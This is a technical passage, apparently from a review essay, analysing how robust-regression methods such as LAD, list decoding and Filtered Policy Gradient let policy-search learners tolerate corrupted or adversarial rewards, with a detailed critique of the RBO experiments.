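The March and July results for ARS are hard to reconcile for two robots. On Hopper, ARS learned nothing in March but almost matched RBO in July, though 20% of the measurements were corrupted both times. On Walker2d, ARS kept up with RBO in March at 15% corruption but reached only 172 in July at 20%. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the results depended heavily on other settings, or on chance.

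On Humanoid, some of the gap in the July table may not be due to corrupted rewards. RBO had already beaten ARS on this robot in March with uncorrupted rewards, using 600 perturbations for a network of 636 parameters.

### Random errors or an attacker?

Choromanski and colleagues call the noise adversarial, but they report only that they corrupted a certain percentage of the computed rewards at each iteration. They do not describe an attacker who examines the perturbations and chooses which measurements to falsify to do the most damage. *ES-MAML* (2019), which shares several authors with the RBO paper, adds "enormous additive noise" to randomly chosen rewards in its own test and describes this as the same type of corruption.

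LAD handles corruption much more easily when the corrupted positions are random, and it then tolerates any rate below one half, given enough measurements. Success at 20% or 25% corruption is therefore well within LAD's range, and provides little evidence about the 23.9% limit for an adaptive adversary.

The linear policy in the March Hopper test turned 11 observations into 3 motor commands, so it had 33 parameters, and the 500 perturbations supplied about 15 measurements for each. By Donoho and Tanner's thresholds, that is enough to correct random errors in more than 60% of the measurements, but they guarantee correction of malicious errors only below 17%. The test's 100 false rewards were random and made up 20% of the measurements, so LAD should have recovered the gradient easily, apart from the effect of small errors. An attacker who controlled 100 rewards might have prevented this.

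The Minitaur test with 4,000 perturbations is the only one in which the theory gives good reason to expect success whatever the attacker does. It had about 48 measurements per parameter, and its corruption rate of 10% was below even the guaranteed threshold for malicious errors. The theory's thresholds are only a guide here, because they apply to large problems in which the uncorrupted measurements are exact, and this test had 84 parameters and a curved reward function.

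A harsher test would be easy to run in a simulator, because the experimenter knows the true rewards. The attack could reverse the sign of only the largest changes in reward. If F is linear and there are many measurements, reversing the largest 12.4% would cancel the expected update of basic ES, by the same kind of calculation that gives 23.9% for LAD. Between those two rates, LAD should still find the gradient while the expected ES update points the wrong way. The test would not need enormous false values, which are the kind most likely to hurt ARS.

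The tests probably also left the unperturbed policy's reward uncorrupted, since LAD cannot correct an enormous error in that baseline. The corresponding test in *ES-MAML* corrupts only the rewards of perturbed policies.

### Fewer measurements than parameters

Error correction cannot explain the Minitaur result with 32 perturbations, the source of the 25% in the March abstract. With 84 unknowns and only 32 reports, LAD without a penalty has a 52-dimensional family of solutions that fit every report exactly, including the eight false ones. An exact fit leaves no errors that could be used to reject a report. Even a learner who knew which eight were false would have only 24 equations for the 84 unknowns.

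Choromanski and colleagues take this test as evidence that RBO handles substantial noise even when k is far below d. They name LP decoding as the method for the run with 4,000 perturbations, but the text on the smaller run refers only to RBO. The variant matters here. If it was LAD with a penalty on the squared entries of v, there is a simple explanation. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives

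v = (1/4kα) Σ s_i z_i,

where s_i is +1 if the report lies above the fitted value, −1 if it lies below, and somewhere in between if the fit is exact. A false reward can therefore contribute no more to the update than a clean one can with a perturbation of the same length, however large the error. With a heavy penalty the fit stays close to zero, each s_i is just the sign of the measured change in reward, and the method becomes the sign-weighted average discussed under rank weighting.

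A method can tolerate random corruption if it limits the influence of each corrupted reward. Suppose F is linear and eight of the 32 signs are random. The expected component of the sign-weighted average along the gradient falls from 0.80 to 0.60, while its random part, perpendicular to the gradient, stays at about 1.6, so progress slows by a quarter. In basic ES, eight random errors, each a hundred times as large as the usual change in reward, would add a random component along the gradient almost nine times as large as the true one. Each update would then be about as likely to lower the reward as to raise it.

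Ridge regression would not have helped much. With so few random perturbations in 84 dimensions, the perturbations are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the ridge estimate is roughly a multiple of the ES average and is still affected by the false rewards. A penalty on the absolute values of the gradient's entries could in principle allow true error correction with k below d, but only if very few of those entries were nonzero. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since all 84 weights help to control the same gait.

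On the Minitaur, at least, all the methods learned about equally well without corruption, which fits the idea of limited influence. The trajectory generator cannot explain the difference under corruption, because ARS trained the same kind of policy. Reusing old rewards cannot explain it either, because it supplies only one or two of the 32 measurements.

RBO also outperformed ARS on the MuJoCo robots when no rewards were corrupted, so correcting corrupted rewards cannot explain all of its advantage. With 100 perturbations and no corruption, RBO learned good policies for Swimmer (253 parameters) and Pusher (273 parameters). Under ARS, Swimmer drifted to the side and Pusher's arm did not get close to the object.

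### The nearest thing to a replication

*ES-MAML* reports a small separate test of RBO, though not by independent researchers. The test involves meta-learning, which trains a starting policy to adapt quickly to a new task. A simulated Swimmer has to adapt to swimming either forwards or backwards, with 25% of the rewards used for adaptation corrupted. RBO was no more robust than the ordinary ES estimate. The paper calls the experiment preliminary and suggests that the ES version is itself somewhat robust.

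The result may also be due to having too few measurements for the number of policy parameters. By default, the experiments in that paper use 20 perturbations for each adaptation, and five of these would have corrupted rewards here. Even a linear policy for the standard Swimmer has 16 parameters, and a network with 32 hidden units has hundreds. The 15 correct equations cannot determine 16 unknowns, so no regression method could have recovered the gradient without further assumptions. The result is therefore weak evidence against LAD, but it does show that an RBO update is not necessarily robust when measurements are scarce.

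The experiment may also have been an easy test for ES, because it corrupted rewards only in the adaptation step and not in the training of the starting policy. Training could have produced a policy that compensates for unreliable adaptation, for instance by relying less on it.

### The choice of opponents

ARS was a natural baseline in 2019 because it had outperformed earlier ES methods and had already trained Minitaur policies. But it is easy to beat when some rewards are false, because it weights perturbations by raw differences in reward and its filter favours falsely high rewards. On the Minitaur with 25% corruption, the filtered version did not work at all, and Choromanski and colleagues plotted only the version without the filter.

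ARS also measures its perturbations in mirrored pairs. If each reward has a 25% chance of being false, about 44% of the pairs contain at least one false reward. With unpaired perturbations, only about 25% of RBO's equations would be corrupted, even before LAD reduces the effect of the false rewards.

The tests omit an obvious comparison with ES using rank weights, which Salimans and colleagues had adopted against outliers two years earlier. Ranks also limit the influence of each false reward. But Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024), in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that CMA-ES, a widely used rank-based method, may do badly when evaluations are noisy. Without the comparison, it is unclear how much of RBO's lead over ARS comes from the regression and how much from simply limiting the influence of outliers.

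TRPO and PPO are even harder to compare, because they learn from the rewards of individual steps. The July description gives the corruption as a percentage of "the computed rewards", which could mean the rewards of single steps or of whole rollouts. Corrupting a fifth of the rollouts would leave most of the data intact, but hardly any rollout would have a correct total if a fifth of the step rewards were corrupted. Both methods ran with the default settings of a public implementation, with no adjustment for corrupted data.

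RBO and ARS used the same step size and perturbation scale in all experiments, so neither method was tuned to the test. The common setting may have suited RBO better, however, because Mania and colleagues had tuned the ARS settings to each robot.

### Few random seeds

The figure and table captions in the July version list three or five random seeds, and the MuJoCo plots in the March version average over five. That is very few for ARS. Mania and colleagues had found that it succeeded on Walker2d 20% of the time, and at that rate the median of five runs would be a failure 94% of the time even with uncorrupted rewards. The false rewards probably did damage, since 172 is a very low reward, but the gap between 172 and 2,230 is a poor measure of how much.

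ARS succeeded 70% of the time on most tasks, and at that rate the median of five runs would still be a failure about 16% of the time. The near-ties on Hopper and HalfCheetah are just as uncertain as the large gaps, and with more seeds, either near-tie could have become a clear win for one method.

### From the simulator to real robots

Choromanski and colleagues ran a Minitaur policy on the physical robot, and it walked. All of the training, including the corruption, had taken place in simulation, so the demonstration shows that the gait transferred from the simulator but does not test whether RBO can learn from errors in real measurements.

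Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* that repeated runs of the same policy on a real Minitaur robot could quickly diverge, because small differences in how the feet touch the ground lead to very different movements. The noise was often correlated from run to run, and some runs failed catastrophically. Google Research's *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics* (2020) also describes moving to a real robot as a challenge, despite good results in simulation.

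Song and colleagues, including Choromanski, adopted the RBO paper's assumption that some rewards may be off by any amount, but not its regression. Their method, batch hill-climbing, tries several perturbed policies at once and moves to the one with the highest reported reward. A falsely high reward could make it choose a worse policy, while a falsely low one only removes a candidate. Their guarantee therefore allows unlimited errors only in the negative direction and only in a limited number of rewards, and the others must stay within a fixed distance of the truth. These conditions suit a robot that sometimes falls over, but not a faulty sensor that falsely reports success.

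After training in simulation, the Minitaur adapted to a weak battery and a 500-gram weight on one side with only 50 rollouts, or 150 seconds of walking. It needed the same amount of data to adapt to a slippery floor. Song and colleagues explain that they could not use regression because hill-climbing does not estimate a gradient. Fifty rollouts would also have been too few to determine even one gradient by regression. The policy receives the robot's roll and pitch, eight motor angles and a phase signal, and issues eight commands. A linear policy with those inputs and outputs has at least 88 weights.

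Later table-tennis robots at Google also used other protections. *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses ES with filtering and reward normalisation, and reports that averaging repeated rollouts was important for training good policies. *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes a successor, Blackbox Gradient Sensing, which can also fine-tune policies on the physical robot. It combines repeated rollouts with orthogonal perturbations and ranks each mirrored pair by the absolute difference between its two rewards. This ranking favours perturbations with a strong effect, but a single grossly false reward also creates a large difference. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so this system would be more vulnerable to arbitrary corruption than LAD.

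Like Google's compiler-optimisation library, Google DeepMind's *Iris* has a link to RBO. This open-source library for blackbox optimisation on many machines lists the RBO paper among its associated publications, along with the work on table tennis and on adapting the Minitaur. Neither of those two projects uses robust regression to estimate its updates.

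## Regression methods that tolerate more corruption, 2018 to 2026

Against an adaptive adversary, LAD fails once more than 23.9% of the measurements are false, although the data may still determine the gradient when a much larger share is false. No method can succeed once half are false, because the false measurements can then support another gradient as well as the clean ones support the true gradient. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) describes the same limit for estimating averages.

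When fewer than half of the measurements are corrupted, an exhaustive search would still find the true gradient from enough exact clean measurements, so the obstacle between 23.9% and 50% corruption is computation. In 2018 Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time method, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, can withstand every corruption rate below one half.

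### Getting more out of LAD

Karmalkar and Price showed that, with some multiple of d/ε² measurements, LAD succeeds at a corruption rate of ρ* − ε, but an adversary can still prevent exact recovery at a rate of ρ* + ε. A better proof therefore cannot raise LAD's limit above ρ*.

Sparse gradients need fewer measurements. If only s of the d entries are nonzero, the learner can minimise the sum of absolute errors while keeping the sum of the absolute entries of v below a limit λ. The number of measurements needed then grows with s log(d/s) instead of d. For 10,000 parameters of which 50 affect the reward, s log(ed/s) is about 315. However, a λ that is too small excludes the true gradient, and one that is too large adds error in proportion to the excess. Close to ρ*, the number of measurements in this theorem also grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

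The learner could also change the perturbations. LAD's limit is below one half because some measurements respond much more strongly than others to any given direction. Making the perturbations equal in length reduces this variation and, by the half-weight calculation that gives ρ*, raises the limit to one third for two parameters and 29% for three. With hundreds of parameters the gain disappears, because Gaussian perturbations already have nearly equal lengths. Perturbing one parameter at a time is far worse, because an adversary can ruin one entry of the gradient by falsifying half of the measurements for that parameter, which is about 0.2% of the total when there are 253 parameters.

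The limit also depends on what each measurement records. *Adversarial Phase Retrieval via Nonlinear Least Absolute Deviation* (Huang, Li and Xu, 2023) found that it drops to 20.4% if measurements give only the size of each dot product, without its sign, and to 11.9% if they give its square. Policy search keeps the higher limit because it measures changes in reward, which have a sign.

### Powers below one

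ℓ_p regression minimises Σ |y_i − z_i·v|^p. LAD is the case p = 1. With a smaller p, large entries count for less, because |u|^p approaches 1 for every nonzero u as p approaches zero. The method then comes close to counting the equations that v fails to satisfy, and the majority wins. The half-weight calculation gives a limit of 34.1% for p = 0.5 and 46.2% for p = 0.1.

In the one-parameter example with perturbations −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, coordinated false reports at 0.2 and 0.3 outweigh the clean reports under LAD, with a total weight of 0.5 against 0.4. With p = 0.5, each weight becomes the square root of the perturbation's size. The clean weights then total 1.08 and the false ones 0.99, so the method returns the true gradient, 2.

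The minimum is hard to find. For p below 1, the loss has a sharp cusp wherever an equation holds exactly, so any vector that satisfies d independent equations is a local minimum, and there can be very many such vectors. Descending from the LAD estimate does not help, since above ρ* an adversary can choose that estimate and place it at one of these minima. According to Karmalkar and Price, ℓ_p regression seems to be NP-hard in general, and hard even to approximate.

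### Leaving out the worst measurements

Iterative hard thresholding fits a gradient by least squares, sets aside the measurements with the largest errors, and fits again. If the only false report is a value of −100 at 0.3, the first fit gives a gradient of about −157, and the largest error is at 0.3. The second fit leaves out that measurement and gives exactly 2.

The method fails when two false reports are coordinated. If the false reports at 0.2 and 0.3 are both consistent with −300, the first fit is about −205, and the two largest errors are at 0.3 and at −0.2, where the measurement is clean. The next fit is −199 and has the same two largest errors, so the method stops.

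Karmalkar and Price report that a 2015 version is proven to recover the gradient only up to a corruption rate of 1/65, or 1.5%. In their one-parameter experiment with 1,000 measurements, it tolerated more corruption than that but less than LAD, which failed at 23.9%. A 2018 method based on robust averaging also failed at 23.9%.

Least trimmed squares looks for the subset of a given size that some gradient fits best, without relying on an initial fit. In the example with two false reports, the three clean measurements are the only three that a single gradient fits exactly, so the method returns a gradient of 2 even though 40% of the measurements are false. Several estimators have a breakdown point of one half, but all the known ones take time exponential in the number of parameters.

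*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) replaced the search for the best subset with a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Its guarantee covers false perturbations as well as false rewards, but only at low corruption rates. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) gave the same protection in time proportional to kd/ρ⁶, up to logarithmic factors. At a corruption rate of 10%, the factor 1/ρ⁶ is a million. Protection against false perturbations is mostly unnecessary in policy search, because the learner knows its own perturbations.

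### Returning several candidates

When fewer than half of the measurements are clean, a method can still return a short list that contains the right gradient. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this, and *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) independently reached a similar result.

An adversary can make exponentially many gradients fit enough of the measurements to be candidates. To keep the list short, Karmalkar and colleagues choose groups of measurements so that each group is consistent with one gradient and the groups together use all the measurements as evenly as possible. Some of the groups must then contain clean measurements, which puts the true gradient on the list. If a share α of the measurements is clean, the list has at most a constant times 1/α entries.

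This works only if few perturbations are perpendicular to any one direction. Gaussian perturbations meet this condition, but perturbing a random half of the weights in each rollout violates it, because half of the rollouts then carry no information about any given weight.

A list of candidate gradients is more useful in policy search than in many other applications of regression, because the learner can test each candidate by taking a small step along it and measuring the reward. If most rewards are corrupted, these tests need a few rollouts on a trusted machine.

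The method is too slow to use in practice. Its running time grows as (d/α) to a power of order 1/α⁸, and 1/α⁸ is about 15,000 when 30% of the measurements are clean. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that some such growth is unavoidable. It proves a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of limited accuracy. The bound on their complexity is d to a power that itself grows as a power of 1/α.

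### Where the open question stands

A list is also useful when most measurements are clean, because the learner can check which candidate fits most of them. *List-decodable Covariance Estimation* (Ivkov and Kothari, 2022) gave an algorithm that produces a suitable list. The algorithm treats each perturbation and its target as one vector of d + 1 numbers. If the clean measurements are exact, all their vectors are perpendicular to (∇F, −1), so finding the direction in which they do not vary gives the gradient. The adversary may inspect the whole sample before deciding what to replace.

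An inference from the 2022 theorem settles the question for Gaussian perturbations and exact clean measurements. In that case, a polynomial-time method exists for every fixed corruption rate below one half. With enough clean measurements, the true gradient satisfies more equations than any other vector, as in the exhaustive search, so the learner can find it by counting how many equations each vector in the list satisfies. The method has no practical use yet because it needs too many measurements. Their number is d to a power of order 1/α⁶, and 1/α⁶ is about 21 when 40% of measurements are false. If the hidden factors were 1, a policy with 253 parameters would need more than 10⁵¹ rollouts for one update.

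The covariance theorem also applies when the clean measurements have small errors in the form of independent Gaussian noise. It then bounds the gradient error by a constant times the noise, but at 40% corruption that constant exceeds 10¹⁶, again taking the hidden factors to be 1. The argument does not cover small errors chosen by an adversary, which Karmalkar and Price allowed.

The result of Chen and colleagues needs far fewer measurements, but it concerns averages. They estimate an average in polynomial time at every corruption rate below one half, from a number of samples proportional to d log d. Since the ES estimate is an average of the vectors y_i z_i/σ², a learner could apply their method to these vectors. For a linear F with exact clean rewards and many measurements, the error would be at most a constant times

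‖∇F‖ √(ρ/(1 − 2ρ)).

An estimate of zero has an error of ‖∇F‖, so this bound is useful only when the factor after ‖∇F‖, times the constant, is below 1. The square root rises from 0.35 at 10% corruption to 1.4 at 40%. The method therefore does not guarantee a useful direction when corruption is near 50%, where an alternative to LAD would be most useful.

### When the adversary cannot choose the locations

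*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting close to policy search. The perturbations are Gaussian and never corrupted. Each reward is corrupted with probability ρ, and the false value may depend on the perturbation. This is in effect fixed-support corruption, because chance decides which rewards the adversary can change. The clean rewards contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ.

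For low corruption rates, they prove that LAD estimates the gradient with an error of order

(τ/σ)(√(d/k) + ρ).

More rollouts reduce the first term but not the second. Diakonikolas and colleagues found an error in an earlier paper's claimed proof that no method could do better. Their estimator divides the second term by √log(kρ²/d + e), so its error tends to zero as k/d grows.

With one parameter, the method discards the short perturbations and applies LAD to the rest, because a long perturbation changes the reward more and the noise then matters less. In many dimensions, nearly all perturbations have the same length, so the estimator has to look for large components separately in every direction, which is not feasible. The gain would be small anyway. At 10% corruption, the method would reduce the second term by a factor of about 1.6 with 1,000 measurements per parameter, and by a factor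 of only 3 with a million. Longer perturbations would help more if F were linear, but in policy search they increase the error from curvature.

The paper also gives evidence, again from statistical query algorithms, that no polynomial-time method can reduce the second term below the order of ρ. If the adversary also chooses the locations, no method can do so, even with unlimited computation, and regression with the Huber loss comes within a logarithmic factor of this optimum. At low corruption rates, more elaborate methods can therefore improve little on simple convex ones.

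Corruption is even easier to correct when the errors are independent of the perturbations. d'Orsi and colleagues proved that regression with the Huber loss then finds the gradient even if nearly all the measurements are corrupted. When a fraction α of the measurements is clean, the method needs a number of measurements proportional to d/α², so 90% corruption multiplies the requirement by about 100.

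They also give a much faster method for Gaussian perturbations. For each parameter j, it takes the median of the ratios y_i/z_ij. Each ratio equals the j-th entry of the gradient plus a disturbance from the other parameters and the error. Since z_ij is as often positive as negative, the disturbance is symmetric around zero and does not shift the median. The method then subtracts the estimated effect from the targets and repeats this with fresh measurements. A variant handles sparse gradients. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) also develops efficient estimators for the sparse case.

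Few real faults meet this condition, though a sensor that sometimes adds 1,000 points at random does. A worker that skips the rollout and returns the unperturbed policy's reward violates it, because the error exactly cancels the true change in reward. If more than half of the workers do this, their reports all fit a gradient of zero, and LAD will return zero.

Sometimes the learner knows which sources are less reliable. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, analyse data in which each sample has its own known probability of being false. Their estimator uses only the samples whose probability is at most some threshold t, chosen to minimise

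d/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of such samples. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rollouts with a 1% chance of error and 9,000 from a cheaper source with a 30% chance. With 50 parameters, this sum is 0.05 for the reliable rollouts alone and 0.095 for all of them, so the learner should discard the cheap ones. With 253 parameters, the sums are 0.25 and 0.12, and it should keep them. The rule ignores constant factors and allows for false perturbations too, so it is only a rough guide for policy search.

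### The cost for small and large policies

The next table compares the methods for a policy with 253 parameters and 1,000 measurements. The corruption rates it lists are the most each method can tolerate when there are very many measurements per parameter, and the limits are lower at this size.

| Method | Corruption limit | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 23.9% | A linear program with 1,253 unknowns |
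| ℓ_p regression, p = 0.5 | 34.1% | Up to 10²⁴⁴ local minima |
| Hard thresholding | 1.5% proved | Repeated fits of about 64 million multiplications each |
| Least trimmed squares | 50% | About 10²⁹⁹ subsets of half the measurements |
| Coordinate medians | Nearly 100%, for errors unrelated to the perturbations | About 253,000 divisions |

Of these methods, only LAD has a substantial guarantee against an adaptive adversary and is manageable to compute. Computing medians takes less work, but an adversary who sees the perturbations can shift the result.

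For a policy with a million parameters, the number of rollouts remains the main obstacle for all these methods unless the gradient is sparse. Storage is also a problem for LAD, because two million perturbations of that size contain 2 × 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes at four bytes each. The median method can avoid storing the perturbations by regenerating them from their random seeds, one parameter at a time.

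## Other ways of learning from corrupted rewards, 2020 to 2026

Policy gradient methods such as TRPO learn from every step of a rollout instead of from its total reward. One corrupted rollout can therefore add a thousand bad entries to the data, some of which may be false states rather than false rewards.

### An adversary inside the episode

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, study policy gradients under an adversary that knows the task, the learning algorithm and the whole training history so far. At every step of an episode (their term for a rollout), the adversary sees the learner's action and its true outcome, and may then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state. The only restriction is that at most a fraction ε of all episodes may contain such changes.

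Under these rules, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy, however many episodes it runs. The proof uses a task with a single decision. The safe action leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The risky action leads to the good state with probability (1 + ε)/2 in one version of the task and (1 − ε)/2 in the other. With a discount factor of γ per step, the wrong choice lowers the expected return by ε/(2(1 − γ)).

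The adversary can make the second version look like the first by turning a bad outcome into a good one in a share ε of the episodes. A learner that cannot tell the versions apart will choose wrongly in one of them at least half the time. The adversary's budget is large enough with probability at least one half, so the learner fails with probability at least one quarter. With γ = 0.99 and 1% corruption, the loss is 0.5 points out of a maximum of about 100.

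This does not contradict LAD's exact recovery below ρ*, which requires exact clean measurements. Here the clean outcomes vary by chance, so a false success looks like a chance success. RBO would face the same difficulty with a robot that succeeds or fails at random.

### Natural policy gradient as a regression

Zhang and colleagues start from natural policy gradient (NPG), a close relative of TRPO. They describe each state-action pair by a known feature vector φ, of length at most 1, and assume that the expected future reward is always a linear function w·φ. In each update, NPG runs M episodes, each of which supplies a feature vector and the sum of the rewards that followed. NPG fits w to these data by least squares, with the length of w capped at W, and adds a multiple of w to the policy parameters.

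This NPG update is a regression, as in RBO. Its rows, which the adversary can falsify, are features of states that the learner visited, whereas RBO's rows are perturbations that the learner chose and knows. Replacing least squares with LAD would not be safe here because LAD does not tolerate false rows.

If the false rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, like the true average rewards, NPG needs no repair. Because the features, the rewards and w are all bounded, each false episode has a limited effect on the fit, and a share ε of them raises the mean squared prediction error by an amount proportional to ε. The policy's loss depends on the typical size of the prediction error, which is the square root of the mean square. The final loss is therefore of order √ε, or more fully

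W √(Aκε/(1 − γ)³).

Here A is the number of actions, and κ measures how well the states where training starts cover those the best policy visits. The best possible value of κ is 1.

The bound does not grow directly with the number of features, but it is very loose for long tasks. One example has γ = 0.99, two actions, κ = 1 and a best total reward of 100, which requires W to be at least 100. With the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is below the trivial limit of 100 only if fewer than one episode in two million is corrupted.

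### Filtered Policy Gradient

Unbounded false rewards can ruin the least-squares fit. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces it with SEVER, an existing method that alternates between fitting and removing suspect data:

1. Fit w by least squares to the remaining data.
2. For each data point, compute the gradient of its squared error with respect to w, which indicates how that point would change the fit.
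3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each point by its squared deviation from the average in that direction.
4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove the points above it and return to the first step.

Each round removes points with probability proportional to their scores. As long as the average score is above the threshold, the total score of the false points is at least as high as that of the clean ones, so each round removes at least as many false points as clean ones on average.

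Some false points may remain, but only if they add little variation. A share ε of the points can then shift the average gradient by order √ε, compared with order ε when the rewards are bounded. The mean squared prediction error is also of order √ε, and taking the square root again gives a final loss of order ε^(1/4). At 1% corruption, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32. To halve ε^(1/4), the corruption rate has to fall by a factor of 16.

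The proof covers the filter only when at most one sixteenth of an update's data is corrupted. It allows for updates with more corruption but treats them as lost. The number of episodes it requires grows as the inverse sixth power of the target loss, so halving the target requires 64 times as many episodes.

Both guarantees hold only if training starts from states that cover those the best policy visits. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores to find such states. Its loss is of order d²ε^(1/7) for d features and corruption level ε. With ten features and 1% corruption, that factor is already about 52.

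### The MuJoCo attacks

Zhang and colleagues built the filter into TRPO and trained policies on six MuJoCo tasks, with three random seeds each. The attack corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor δ. They tried seven values of δ from 1 to 64 and kept the most harmful one for each algorithm.

Ordinary TRPO failed on all six tasks, and δ = 64 was always the most harmful value. On Humanoid, TRPO still learned well when δ was 4 or less. FPG did about as well as TRPO had done without an attack, though the scores appear only as learning curves. In a separate run with δ = 100, HalfCheetah learned to run backwards with TRPO and forwards with FPG.

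A rough calculation explains this pattern. If 1% of episodes have their rewards multiplied by −δ, the average signal is 0.99 − 0.01δ times the true one. This factor is 0.95 for δ = 4, 0.35 for δ = 64, and just below zero for δ = 100. At δ = 64, the corrupted episodes also make the estimate about 6.5 times as noisy.

The practical filter is simpler than the one in the proof. It removes a fixed share, 2ε, of individual time steps, so the user has to supply an upper limit on ε, which the theoretical version does not need. At 1% corruption, it discards 500 of the 25,000 steps in an update. That is half of a full HalfCheetah episode, so the filter cannot remove a whole false episode, although it does remove the steps with the highest scores. It found more of the false data as δ increased. Zhang and colleagues say that designing an optimal attack is an open problem, and choosing episodes more cleverly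 might do more damage than increasing δ.

### How the assumptions differ from RBO's

| | LP decoding in RBO | Filtered Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary can falsify | The total reward of a rollout | Every reward and state in an episode |
| Corruption budget | Below 23.9% in each update | A small share of the whole run |
| Assumption about the task | F is smooth near θ | Future reward is linear in known features |
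| What the bound limits | The error of one gradient estimate | The final policy's loss of reward |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable. RBO's gradient estimate stays accurate up to a corruption rate of 23.9%, but training on accurate gradients can still produce a mediocre policy. FPG's ε^(1/4) describes the distance from the best policy, but only under the linear assumption, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge does not hold in MuJoCo.

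False states are less of a problem for RBO. If an adversary interferes with the simulation during a rollout, the total reward may be wrong, but the learner still has the correct perturbation, so that rollout produces at most one false equation.

FPG has an advantage when corruption comes in bursts. An adversary with a budget of 1% could falsify every episode in 1% of the updates. LAD would then return whatever gradient the adversary chose, and one very long step could ruin the policy. FPG limits the harm because the length of w cannot exceed W. A cap on the length of each step would give RBO similar protection.

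### A small error in every measurement

Much of the recent theory of derivative-free optimisation makes a different assumption: an adversary may falsify every measurement, but by at most α. Bychkov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Zero-Order SGD under High-Order Smoothness and Overparameterized Regime*, calculate how large α can be if the final reward has to come within s of the maximum. For a concave F whose gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the limit is of order

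s²/(dλR²),

where R is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The analysis of RBO leads to the same expression, since a gradient error of √(αdλ) over a distance R costs about R√(αdλ) in reward. With d = 250, λ = 10 and R = 1, rewards accurate to within 1 point are enough to come within 50 points of the maximum. Coming within 5 points takes an accuracy of 0.01.

If F has smoother higher derivatives, the learner can use longer perturbations by varying their lengths and weighting the results so that the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion cancel. The exponent of s then falls from 2 towards 1, which relaxes the limit when s is small, but the factor 1/d remains.

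Random errors are easier to handle. If the errors in the two measurements of a mirrored pair are independent, they cancel on average and add only noise. Bychkov and colleagues give two limits on how large these errors can be. One shrinks with √d instead of d, and the other rises as the learner averages more pairs per update, which does not happen for errors that are a fixed function of the parameters.

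More accurate measurements may also take longer, for example when the learner averages repeated simulations. *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* finds that in such problems, when the objective is strongly concave, accelerated methods can take longer overall. They use momentum to reduce the number of updates, but they need more accurate measurements. If the sharpest curvature is 100 times the weakest, the paper's bounds imply that the accelerated method takes about ten times as long as plain gradient ascent.

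Results of this kind don't help with a few arbitrary errors, because α has to bound the largest one. LAD can tolerate a few large errors, but not small errors that follow a consistent pattern across the measurements. For example, an adversary can add w·z_i to every measurement, for some fixed vector w. All the equations then fit the gradient ∇F + w exactly, and no regression can detect the change. With σ = 0.1, 1,000 perturbations and errors of at most 1, w can have a length of about 3.

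### Heavy-tailed errors

Some measurements contain random errors that are usually small but occasionally very large. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x^1.5, the errors have infinite variance. The typical error in an average of k measurements then shrinks as 1/k^(1/3) instead of the usual 1/√k, so halving it takes eight times as many measurements instead of four times as many.

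Clipping replaces any change in reward beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. This makes the variance finite, but it also shrinks large true changes. The fraction of measurements an adaptive adversary must falsify to cancel the average ES update's component along the gradient can be calculated in the same way as for sign weights, assuming a linear F, exact clean rewards and many measurements. It is about 9% with a threshold of three times the standard deviation of the true changes, and 19% with a threshold of one standard deviation. As the threshold approaches zero, clipping turns into sign weighting and the fraction approaches 23.9%. False rewards inflate the standard deviation of the reported rewards, so the median absolute change is a safer basis for the threshold.

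Another remedy is to run each policy three times and use the median reward. The median is extreme only if at least two of the three errors are extreme, so its variance is finite in the example above. If 5% of rollouts fail independently, only 0.7% of the medians are affected. However, the median estimates the mean correctly only if the errors are symmetric. Suppose a robot earns 1,000 points when it stays up and 100 when it falls, and it falls in 20% of its rollouts. Its mean reward is 820, but the median of three rollouts averages 906, so training on medians would give falls too little weight.

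Another approach is to test each step before accepting it. *Safeguarded Accelerated Adaptive Search under Unreliable Gradient Oracles* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an outside source supplies gradient estimates, whose errors may have infinite variance. The method accepts a step only if the objective improves by at least a fraction θ of the predicted amount. Otherwise it shortens the step and gets a new gradient estimate. With exact gradients, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 allows steps 1.8 times as long, but the improvement guaranteed at the longest allowed step falls by nearly two thirds.

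They prove that, for smooth convex problems, the search reaches a suitable accuracy within a limited number of trials with high probability. In policy search, an ES or regression estimate could supply the gradients, but the proof also requires the objective values used for the test to have small errors. The rollouts used to measure those values would have to come from a trusted machine, since a false reward could make the learner accept a bad step.

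### False numbers from worker machines

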